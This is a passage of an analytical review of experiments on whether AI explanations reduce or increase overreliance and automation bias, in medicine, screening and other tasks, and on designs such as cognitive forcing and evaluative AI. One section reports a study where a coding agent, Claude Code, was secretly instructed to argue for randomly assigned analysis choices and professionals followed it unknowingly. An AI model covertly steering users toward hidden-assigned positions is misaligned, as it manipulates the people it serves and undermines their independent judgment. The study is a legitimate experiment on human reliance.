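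The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 gaze fixations per scenario compared with 704 when it was safe. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe recommendations and 75 for safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" the doctors when the recommendation was unsafe, and that nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself.

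However, they acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. The figures of 94 and 75 appear to be averages per explanation. If so, the four explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, which isn't negligible.

The doctors did not simply adopt the unsafe doses. Their final noradrenaline doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from safe ones. For fluid, the distances were similar, at 155 millilitres per hour for unsafe recommendations and 171 for safe ones. But these distances also depend on how far the recommendation was from the doctor's first dose, so they don't measure the AI's influence.

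Every doctor saw all four explanations, so the experiment can show how much doctors looked at the explanations but not whether explanations changed how they responded to unsafe advice. The doctors rated explanations in general 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average. But their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it, which is another reason to be wary of ratings.

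### Admitting cancer patients with COVID-19

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) report that explanations reduced automation bias but may have increased confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They studied CORONET, an online tool that helps clinicians decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital.

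Twenty-three healthcare professionals made decisions about ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw the tool's recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP plot and a chart comparing the patient's score with those of earlier patients. The tool made one wrong recommendation in each set of five, to discharge a patient who needed admission because of recent chemotherapy, which the tool didn't take into account.

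Of the 23 participants, 15 (65%) followed the wrong recommendation that came without an explanation, and 11 (48%) followed the wrong one that came with an explanation. The explanation may have reduced overreliance, but the two recommendations were for different patients, and everyone saw them in the same order. The second patient's need for admission may have been easier to recognise. When the tool was right, participants agreed with it nearly 90% of the time, but the paper doesn't give separate averages for cases with and without explanations.

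The claims about bias rest mainly on how long people took to decide:

| Median time per decision | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 48 s | 38 s |
| Disagreed with the tool | 61 s | 84 s |

Wysocki and colleagues suggest that people agreed with recommendations faster when they saw explanations because the explanations confirmed what they already thought. But participants did not record a first judgment, so we can't tell which recommendations matched their initial views. They had also practised on five patients before they saw any explanations, which could have made them faster. Eight of the ten recommendations were right, so quick agreement was usually a good decision.

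The evidence for reduced automation bias is that participants spent longer on decisions where they disagreed with the tool, but this increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). People can also think for longer without catching more errors.

A SHAP plot was also poorly suited to these errors. It showed how the tool had weighted the facts it used, but the patients needed admission for a reason the tool did not take into account. To catch the error, participants had to notice what was missing from the plot. Thirteen of the 23 said the explanations did not change their understanding of when and why the tool was wrong, and 17% of participants understood this less well afterwards.

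### Marks on X-rays and brain scans

Some experiments have found that visual explanations make clinicians more accurate. Gaube and colleagues (2023) had physicians diagnose X-rays with advice that was always correct. They labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist, and some of it came with marks on the image. Physicians were most accurate when the advice had both marks and an AI label, and those who weren't radiologists benefited most. The researchers suggested that such software could be especially useful to doctors in internal and emergency medicine, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

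The experiment included no wrong advice, so the whole gain came from using right advice. The same marks might have made wrong advice more convincing, but this experiment couldn't test that.

In a later experiment, reported in Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues' *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They reviewed every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. Yesil's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026) summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the others were less experienced physicians and trainees. The AI was right 80% of the time.

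The annotations reduced underreliance and improved accuracy, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. The reported benefit therefore came from clinicians accepting the AI's correct advice rather than from catching its mistakes.

It is less clear how large an effect the annotations have on their own. Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28), which would, for example, raise a clinician's accuracy from 80% to about 88%. But the comparison was with no AI, so the increase includes the effect of seeing the AI's answer.

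Annotations may work here for the same reason that highlighted paths worked in large mazes. A small bleed is hard to find among the many images in a CT scan, but a clinician can look at a marked spot and judge whether there is blood. Annotations therefore help a clinician who doubts a correct warning. They are less useful when the AI misses a bleed, because there is nothing to mark. Clinicians also do not always reject a false mark, as the aneurysm readings showed.

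Gaube and colleagues found that underreliance reduced accuracy more than overreliance did. One reason could be that the AI gave correct advice four times as often as incorrect advice.

*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) describes a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI scans and endoscopy. Participants made their own diagnosis first and then saw the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

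### Skin lesions

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) tested explanations designed to resemble a specialist's reasoning. Their system named features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked where they appeared. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), 116 clinicians diagnosed the same images three times, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with the explanation as well. The explanations increased confidence and trust compared with the answer alone, but did not significantly improve accuracy.

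Accuracy did improve in a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI. This figure combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the gain could have come from either.

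*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature Medicine* study, describes an experiment in which 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 cases from skin photographs. Some groups saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation from a language model. About 79% of the AI's predictions were right.

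The task was hard, and without AI the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points among those who saw only the prediction and its confidence, and by 17.7 points among those who also saw a language model's explanation. The gains came from correct predictions, since wrong ones had almost no effect on accuracy in any format.

Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. This holds on average, but the 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and the language model's explanation was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

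Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors, because their accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong. But that result doesn't show how often physicians accepted wrong advice. If they were right about 11.5% of the time on the cases the AI got wrong before they saw its advice, complete deference could have lowered their accuracy by only about 11.5 points. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis.

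A comparison with 320 medical students gives better evidence that expertise mattered. The students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. In a separate, easier task, members of the public decided whether a lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Language-model explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. When the AI gave only a prediction and its confidence, the gain was 8.6 points and the loss was 14.6 points.

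Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with the language model's explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). When the AI was wrong, their confidence also matched their accuracy better with these explanations than with the other formats. The explanations didn't prevent more errors, but a doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis may be more likely to order a test or ask a colleague.

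### Written explanations of chest X-rays

Other clinicians have been less resistant to written explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations, heatmaps and both together in an experiment with 85 healthcare practitioners who interpreted chest X-rays. The written explanations led to significant overreliance on the AI, and adding a heatmap reduced it. The heatmap may have helped by showing clinicians where on the X-ray to check the written claim, or by making the AI look less certain.

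Three annotators judged whether the AI's advice was correct and, separately, how much correct information each explanation contained. The explanations were more useful to clinicians when correct advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice came with a visibly bad one. The maze experiments were designed to pair advice and explanations this way.

### Heatmaps or similar cases?

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations in medical imaging and concluded that explanations based on examples or on medical concepts look more promising than heatmaps and other feature attributions. Thirty-seven of the studies used feature attribution and 11 used examples. The examples included similar past cases and counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer.

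The table below counts studies of all types of explanation by what they measured and found. The last row covers studies that explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI had misclassified.

| | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety or automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

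Most studies found that explanations increased trust, which isn't evidence that they reduced automation bias. The number of studies reporting better decisions also overstates how much explanations help. It includes Jin's study of neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that increase came from the AI's answer rather than its explanation.

In one survey, 97 clinicians from several specialties rated heatmaps highly for trust and clarity, but in several controlled experiments heatmaps improved accuracy little or not at all. More detail sometimes lowered accuracy. In an experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed AI support, ranging from a plain answer to one that included the tumour's location and the AI's confidence. The extra detail made the clinicians less accurate and did not significantly change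 their trust.

The case for example-based explanations is weaker than the review suggests. Its strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 people preferred counterfactuals to heatmaps and rated them higher for trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and their ratings don't show that anyone made better decisions.

The evidence on decisions comes mainly from two small experiments by Cabitza and colleagues. In one, 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. These are the only two positive results in the table's last row. Both designs, called frictional and judicial, changed both how clinicians received advice and what the explanation contained, so the examples may not fully explain the results.

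By contrast, in another experiment the review mentions, six clinicians who saw prototypes and scores for medical attributes became more confident in the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result under heatmaps, although their classification lists prototypes as example-based explanations.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested prototype-based explanations with clinicians who were estimating fetal age from ultrasound images. The AI's estimates made the clinicians more accurate, but adding the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further on average, and some clinicians did worse with them.

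Xu and colleagues' experiment with the public is one of the few that compare heatmaps and examples on the same task and separate right advice from wrong. Showing people similar images as examples raised accuracy by 10.9 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 17.0 when it was wrong. Heatmaps raised it by 9.5 and lowered it by 15.3. The images were no better at protecting people from the AI's errors, perhaps because the system retrieved only images with the diagnosis the AI had predicted. If the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, people saw melanomas that resembled the mole, but no harmless moles to compare it with.

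## Why do explanations sometimes increase automation bias?

In the skin-lesion experiment, wrong advice misled members of the public more when a language model explained it than when they saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Other experiments have had similar results, and researchers have proposed several reasons. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. They may feel that a system that gives its reasons has taken on responsibility for the decision. The explanation may give them so much to read that they stop checking, or they may adopt the AI's reasons as their own.

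### Faster and more accurate, but no less biased

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several forms of explanation, based on cognitive principles, in a simulated radiology task and a new version of Coloured Trails, a research game in which players cross a board of coloured squares by giving up chips of matching colours. It covers both local explanations, which give the reasons for a single piece of advice, and global ones, which describe how a system behaves in general.

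The explanations did not reduce errors from over-relying on the system, and sometimes increased them. But with explanations, people finished faster and often made more accurate decisions, and they found the work no more or less demanding. Vered and colleagues conclude that explanations helped overall, though the benefits depended heavily on context.

These findings are consistent with each other if explanations lead people to check the AI's advice less often. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 90. In the cases a person checks, they catch 60% of the AI's errors but wrongly reject 20% of its right answers. They accept whatever they don't check. They check every case when there are no explanations, but only half when there are, because the explanations make the advice look sound.

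| | Checks all 100 cases | Checks 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 90) | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | 6 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 84% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |

The person spends half as much time checking and gets six more cases right, but accepts seven of the ten wrong answers instead of four. Checking less raises accuracy whenever

*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *d*

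where *p* is the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of right answers that a check leads the person to reject, and *d* the share of wrong answers that it catches. Here the left side is 0.18 and the right side 0.06. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, the two sides would be 0.14 and 0.18, and checking less would lower accuracy.

In other experiments, people checked less when they had explanations. Warren and colleagues' participants opened fewer of the documents beside an AI's verdict, and Nourani and colleagues' students ran fewer searches. Vered and colleagues' result on effort is harder to explain, because someone who checks half as often should find the work easier. Perhaps reading the explanations took up the effort that people saved by checking less. Alternatively, the explanations may just have helped people understand correct advice faster, which would save time and raise accuracy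 without making people more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Trust, responsibility and car prices

When explanations failed, earlier researchers mostly blamed poor design, or readers who lacked the motivation or AI literacy to use them. Matschak and colleagues propose that explanations can also mislead people who process them as intended, because understanding a system's reasoning makes the system seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome.

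The 200 participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. Of these, 102 also saw a SHAP plot. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that half of its answers were wrong, often in ways people could notice. Participants received no feedback. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far they held it responsible for the result.

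Over the twelve cars, people averaged 0.60 positive consultations and 0.995 negative ones, so the advice did more harm than good. The correlations in the paper imply about 1.14 negative consultations per person with explanations and 0.85 without, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a sample of 200 (*p* is about 0.14). For positive consultations, the averages were about 0.64 with explanations and 0.56 without. The direct comparison therefore doesn't establish whether explanations increased automation bias.

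The claim that they did rests on a mediation analysis, which splits the association between two variables into paths through other variables. Here, explanations made the AI seem more transparent (a coefficient of 0.192), and three paths led from perceived transparency to negative consultations. The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations, so 0.192 is a small effect.

| Path from perceived transparency | Calculation | Effect on negative consultations |
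|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility placed on the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 | +0.173 |

According to this analysis, transparency helps people resist wrong advice, but the added trust and the shift in responsibility more than cancel the benefit. Multiplying the total by the first step gives the net effect of the explanations themselves, which is very small (0.192 × 0.173 = 0.033).

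In the study by Matschak and colleagues, people who found the AI more transparent switched to its answer more often, both when switching helped (positive consultations) and when it harmed (negative consultations). The total effect of perceived transparency on positive consultations was 0.174, almost exactly the same as on negative ones. Matschak and colleagues stress that trust and responsibility significantly predicted negative consultations but not positive ones, and they see a paradox in which explanations increase reliance without helping people recognise when it is warranted. But when an AI is right half the time, indiscriminate reliance would produce similar total effects, so there is no need to suppose that explanations increase harmful switches in particular.

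#### What the paths can show about causes

A mediation analysis can show that the data fit a proposed chain of causes, and how large each link would be if the chain were correct, but not that the chain is correct. The researchers controlled only who saw explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the twelve cars, so people who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent to justify doing so. Someone who likes technology might also give high ratings on every scale and follow more advice, without the ratings causing the behaviour. Matschak and colleagues did test a model in which trust and responsibility influence each other, but that doesn't rule out the decisions influencing the ratings.

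The evidence for the helpful direct path is especially fragile. People who rated the AI as more transparent made slightly more negative consultations, with a correlation of 0.139. The direct path's estimate of −0.255 appears only in a comparison of people who gave the same ratings for trust and responsibility. Because transparency and trust were closely correlated (0.774), few people can have found the AI transparent but incompetent, and the estimate depends heavily on those few. The estimate was barely significant (*p* = 0.045), though it held up in a second type of statistical model.

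Seeing an explanation was also only weakly correlated with trust (0.097) and responsibility (0.100), and neither correlation is distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. A stronger test would vary responsibility directly, for example by telling half the participants that they would have to defend their decisions, and compare the effect of explanations in the two groups.

### Is the presence of an explanation enough?

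People sometimes comply with a request because it comes with a reason, even when the reason tells them nothing. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) tested whether this also happens with software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with a real explanation, a placebo explanation or none. A placebo explanation is worded as a reason but gives the user no information. For example, an app might recommend a soup "because the algorithm selected it". Placebo explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. But the groups were very small, and people can report trusting a system without accepting more of its wrong advice.

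In *On the Influence of Explainable AI on Automation Bias*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2022) gave the same account and ran a small pilot to test how explanations affect decisions. People judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. Explanations tended to increase automation bias, but the pilot had no placebo condition, so the highlighted words themselves could have persuaded people.

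*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) found no such effect in a larger experiment with 300 people recruited online. Half predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and the rest predicted whether people had a high income. Within each task, one group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a rule that was enough to determine it. For example, the AI might predict a high income for anyone who is married and has a degree, whatever the other facts. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

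The AI was correct about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. Its predictions made people more accurate on income, but adding the rules made no significant difference to accuracy in either task. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and the rules did not detectably change how often they followed either kind. Ten of the 100 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with four of the 100 who also saw rules. If the presence of an explanation were enough to signal competence, the rules should have made people follow the AI more.

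Some of the same researchers found a different effect when they tested explanations written as sentences. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people predictions from GPT-4o about incomes or about whether students would pass a class. One group in each task saw only the predictions. The other groups also saw explanations that the model wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none (*p* = 0.03). In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones.

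These two experiments suggest that people respond differently to written reasons than to rules. The comparison isn't controlled, because the experiments were five years apart and used different participants and AI systems. People in 2025 may also have been more used to taking advice from a chatbot. Marusich and colleagues did not include a placebo text. Their neutral explanations still gave reasons, so the effect could come from those reasons or just from seeing a fluent paragraph.

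### Is there too much to read?

Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may fail because more information, even when relevant, doesn't necessarily improve decisions. They point to a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on property prices, in which extra information about the model overloaded people and made them worse at detecting its mistakes.

Their own results give little support to the overload account. People did not take noticeably longer to decide with the rules. Vered and colleagues' participants even finished faster with explanations and did not find the task more demanding. Matschak and colleagues limited the number of features in their plots to prevent overload, but negative consultations still did not fall. None of this is decisive, because an overloaded reader could also skip the explanation and decide quickly.

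In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people took longest to respond after the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared. But they relied on the AI more after the neutral explanations, which took less time to respond to. If overload made people accept advice, the explanations that slowed them most should have produced the most acceptance. To test overload properly, researchers could give the same reasons at different lengths.

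### Adopting the AI's reasons

A good argument for a conclusion may persuade the person who reads it. This resembles the selective accessibility account of anchoring, in which an anchor brings to mind thoughts that support it, except that here the AI supplies the thoughts. If people adopt the AI's reasons, explanations should influence them most when the argument is hard to check.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, found such a pattern when 228 people screened entries to a real MIT Solve competition for global health equity projects. They decided whether each of 48 entries should pass to the next round, working alone, with GPT-4's recommendation, or with its recommendation and a written rationale. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw the rationale.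 When the grounds were objective, the rationale made no significant difference.

A screener can check a factual objection against the application, but can't easily check an opinion about how promising a project is. The result also fits poorly with the idea that an explanation works by its mere presence, because the rationale was present in both cases. The 72 screeners the researchers counted as experts responded much like the others, but they qualified by being employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve and weren't necessarily health specialists.

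Screeners who clicked more while considering a recommendation to reject on objective criteria were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had a rationale. Closer reading may have helped them find mistakes, but Lane and colleagues note that some may have been looking for grounds to overrule a recommendation they already doubted.

Greater agreement did not lead to better decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later version of the paper covering 3,002 screening decisions, Lane and colleagues report that people made better decisions with either form of AI help than without it. The rationales brought no further improvement and may have led people to reject more of the unconventional projects with high potential.

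According to a commercial summary, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), the benchmark was the judgment of four experts. Against that benchmark, rationales led screeners to let through fewer weak projects but reject substantially more good ones. The second kind of mistake may be worse for a competition looking for unusual ideas. Lane and colleagues also link the effect to the high cognitive load of screening, but their three conditions did not vary that load, so the experiment doesn't separate overload from persuasion.

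Whether an explanation gives reasons only for an answer or also against it seems to matter too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct. False trust, measured as the share of wrong answers among those they judged correct, was very high when the explanation gave only reasons for the answer and lowest when it gave reasons for and against. Both conditions included an explanation, so its presence alone can't account for the difference. However, reasons against an answer might signal doubt as well as supply arguments.

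Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on the AI tapered off with the most persuasive writing style, which counts against the idea that people follow the AI simply because its arguments convince them. Texts in that style contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. Supplied reasons also do not always increase automation bias, as Cohen and colleagues found with law-school admission questions.

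#### Experts and an agent that argued its case

*Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) shows how far professionals will follow an AI that argues for a position. In the study, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analysed data with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), participants spent about an hour estimating how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

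The analysis required four choices, such as which measure of productivity to use, each between two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option and to abandon it if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would be expected if the agent had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but flexible analysis seems unlikely to explain an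 effect this large.

The 86% figure measures deference to advice that came with arguments. It isn't an overreliance rate, because neither option was wrong. It also isn't an effect of explanations, because every participant worked with an agent that argued for its recommendation, and nobody knows how many would have followed the recommendation alone.

Participants' accounts fit the idea that people adopt the reasons they are given. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. But people who followed the agent to save time could also have borrowed its arguments afterwards, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along.

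More than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If people deferred mainly because they had handed responsibility to the AI, as Matschak and colleagues suggest, fewer of them would probably have rated it that way.

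## Does changing how an explanation is presented reduce overreliance?

Explanations can fail because people barely read them, or because a one-sided case for the AI's answer persuades them. Some designers therefore hold back part of the explanation, delay it, set opposing evidence beside it or turn it into a question. These changes are supposed to make people think before they accept an answer, and most of them take time or effort.

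### Showing only part of the solution

Suppose an AI suggests the shortest route through a network of roads. A full explanation marks the whole route on the map. A partial one might mark only the first few roads, so the user has to work out the rest and may notice a mistake while doing so. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) classifies partial explanations as a kind of cognitive forcing because people have to reconstruct what is missing.

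De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial solutions in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 264 people looked for shortest paths, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), people who saw partial solutions relied less on the AI's wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. People who saw the complete solution relied on those answers even less.

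This is better evidence for giving explanations than for withholding parts of them. It also fits the cost-benefit account, since someone who sees the whole route can add up the distances straight away, while someone who sees half of it has to work out the rest first. A complete route doesn't prove that no shorter one exists, but it gives the user a length to compare other routes against.

In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong adds that people engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason through the task themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If so, the design helps least on the problems people find hardest, where they are also least likely to notice an error on their own.

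### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people seldom examine individual explanations and instead decide whether to follow an AI based on a general view of its competence. A better explanation won't help someone who isn't reading it, so the researchers kept the explanation the same and changed what people had to do around it.

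In the study, 199 people recruited online saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for each.

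| Condition | What people saw and had to do |
|---|---|
| No AI | Saw only the photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | Saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once |
| Uncertainty | As above, with the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | Had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation |
| Update | Answered alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change the answer |
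| Wait | Waited 30 seconds for the suggestion and explanation |

The last three conditions are the forcing designs. They significantly reduced overreliance compared with the two simple designs, but people using them still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better without the AI.

People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, finding them more difficult and liking and trusting them less. The wait also added half a minute to every meal, which would be hard to justify in a job with dozens of decisions a day. De Jong points out that a company choosing between two otherwise equal tools will be under pressure to pick the faster one.

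*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes the reduction in overreliance as slight and notes that overall performance did not differ significantly. If people accepted fewer wrong suggestions but did no better overall, they may also have rejected more of the right ones. Or overall performance may have improved, but by too little for a study of 199 people in six groups to detect.

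The on-demand design could easily reduce acceptance of right suggestions as well as wrong ones. Suppose people accept 60% of the wrong suggestions they see and 90% of the right ones, but click the button to see a suggestion in only 70% of cases. They then accept 42% of all wrong suggestions and 63% of all right ones, leaving aside cases where they reach the AI's answer by themselves. Overreliance has fallen by 18 percentage points and acceptance of right suggestions by 27, although people are no better at judging the suggestions they see.

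### Is it the explanation or the effort?

Buçinca and colleagues wanted people to engage with the explanations, so every group that had the AI could see them. The study therefore doesn't show whether the explanations helped. Perhaps people in the forcing groups read the list of ingredients, compared it with the photograph and saw that the AI had misidentified something. Or perhaps they just looked harder at the meal and would have done equally well with only the AI's suggestion.

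Separating these possibilities takes four groups, two of which see only the AI's answer. The invented overreliance rates below show why.

| | If effort alone helps | If explanations help once people make an effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 60% |
| Answer with explanation | 60% | 60% |
| Forcing, answer only | 45% | 60% |
| Forcing, answer with explanation | 45% | 45% |

The experiment with meals included only the second and fourth of these groups, and their rates are the same in both columns. Results from the third group, in which people have to think first and then see an answer without reasons, would settle the matter.

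Green and Chen (2019) had some participants make a decision before seeing an algorithm's prediction, while a separate group received explanations. Deciding first improved people's decisions, so requiring effort can apparently help without an explanation. However, this result covers decisions overall and doesn't isolate the cases where the algorithm was wrong.

Other evidence on effort without explanations is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite work in which merely delaying an AI's recommendation improved outcomes, but extra time alone made hardly any difference in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment. This may be because Rastogi's participants could see the AI's prediction during the extra time, whereas people waiting for a recommendation have only the case to think about.

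Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which none of three forcing interventions reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

In *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), de Brito Duarte and Campos argue that people who answer before seeing the AI's advice may anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's. If the AI agrees, they take this as confirmation and stop thinking. If it disagrees, they tend to keep their answer. An experiment would then show less overreliance only because people had become less willing to change their answers, which would also lead them to reject good advice. This is a theoretical argument, not an experimental result.

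### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Miller thinks the recommendation itself is the problem, because people fixate on it and look for evidence about that option while neglecting the others. In Miller's view, the usual contrastive explanation doesn't help much because it gives reasons for the AI's choice and against everything else. Someone who disagrees with the AI is given reasons against their own idea but none for it.

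Miller illustrates the alternative with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any other option you raise, but never offers an answer. Miller calls a system that works like Prudence "evaluative AI".

A doctor using such a system would see the patient's details and perhaps a shortlist of possible diagnoses, with none recommended. If the doctor suspected pneumonia and asked about it, the system would show which findings support that diagnosis and which count against it. If the evidence looked weak, the doctor could ask about heart failure and compare the two. Miller bases this sequence on research into how experts decide. They intuitively pick out a few likely options and then examine them one at a time, and good experts look for evidence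 against an option as well as for it.

This takes time, and Miller recommends it only for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and are accountable for. That would exclude most of the quick judgments in the experiments so far.

When Miller described the two friends during a talk, all but three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Prudence. This is weak evidence that people would like using an AI system that behaves like Prudence. Buçinca's participants did use designs that made them think, and they disliked the most effective ones.

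Under this proposal, overreliance falls to zero by definition, because there is no recommendation to accept. The evidence can still mislead people, for example if the system misreads an X-ray and lists a shadow that isn't there. A fair test therefore has to compare how often people make the wrong decision, particularly on cases where a conventional AI would have given them the wrong answer.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* tested the proposal experimentally and found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Participants made limited use of the evidence. Miller had criticised conventional explanations because people don't engage with them, and removing the recommendation evidently doesn't solve that problem.

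Si and colleagues' contrastive explanations of factual claims, which argued both sides without a verdict, come close to another test of Miller's idea. People who saw them did better than people with ordinary explanations when the AI was wrong, and worse when it was right. If *p* is the share of claims the AI judges correctly, the accuracy rates from that experiment make ordinary explanations (left) and contrastive ones (right) equally good when

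0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) = 0.73*p* + 0.56(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.6. If people responded in the same way to a better or worse AI, the two-sided arguments would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than 60% of the time. With a more accurate AI, people would lose more from doubting its right answers than they gained from catching its mistakes. The two-sided design could still be worthwhile if the mistakes were much more costly than the missed opportunities, as they might be in some medical decisions.

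Weighing arguments for and against every option is demanding, and De Brito Duarte and Campos suggest that the strain could push people back towards deferring to the machine. This seems a greater risk when the design still includes a recommendation, because tired people then have something to defer to. The evidence so far doesn't support this concern. In the study of false trust described earlier, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw reasons on both sides.

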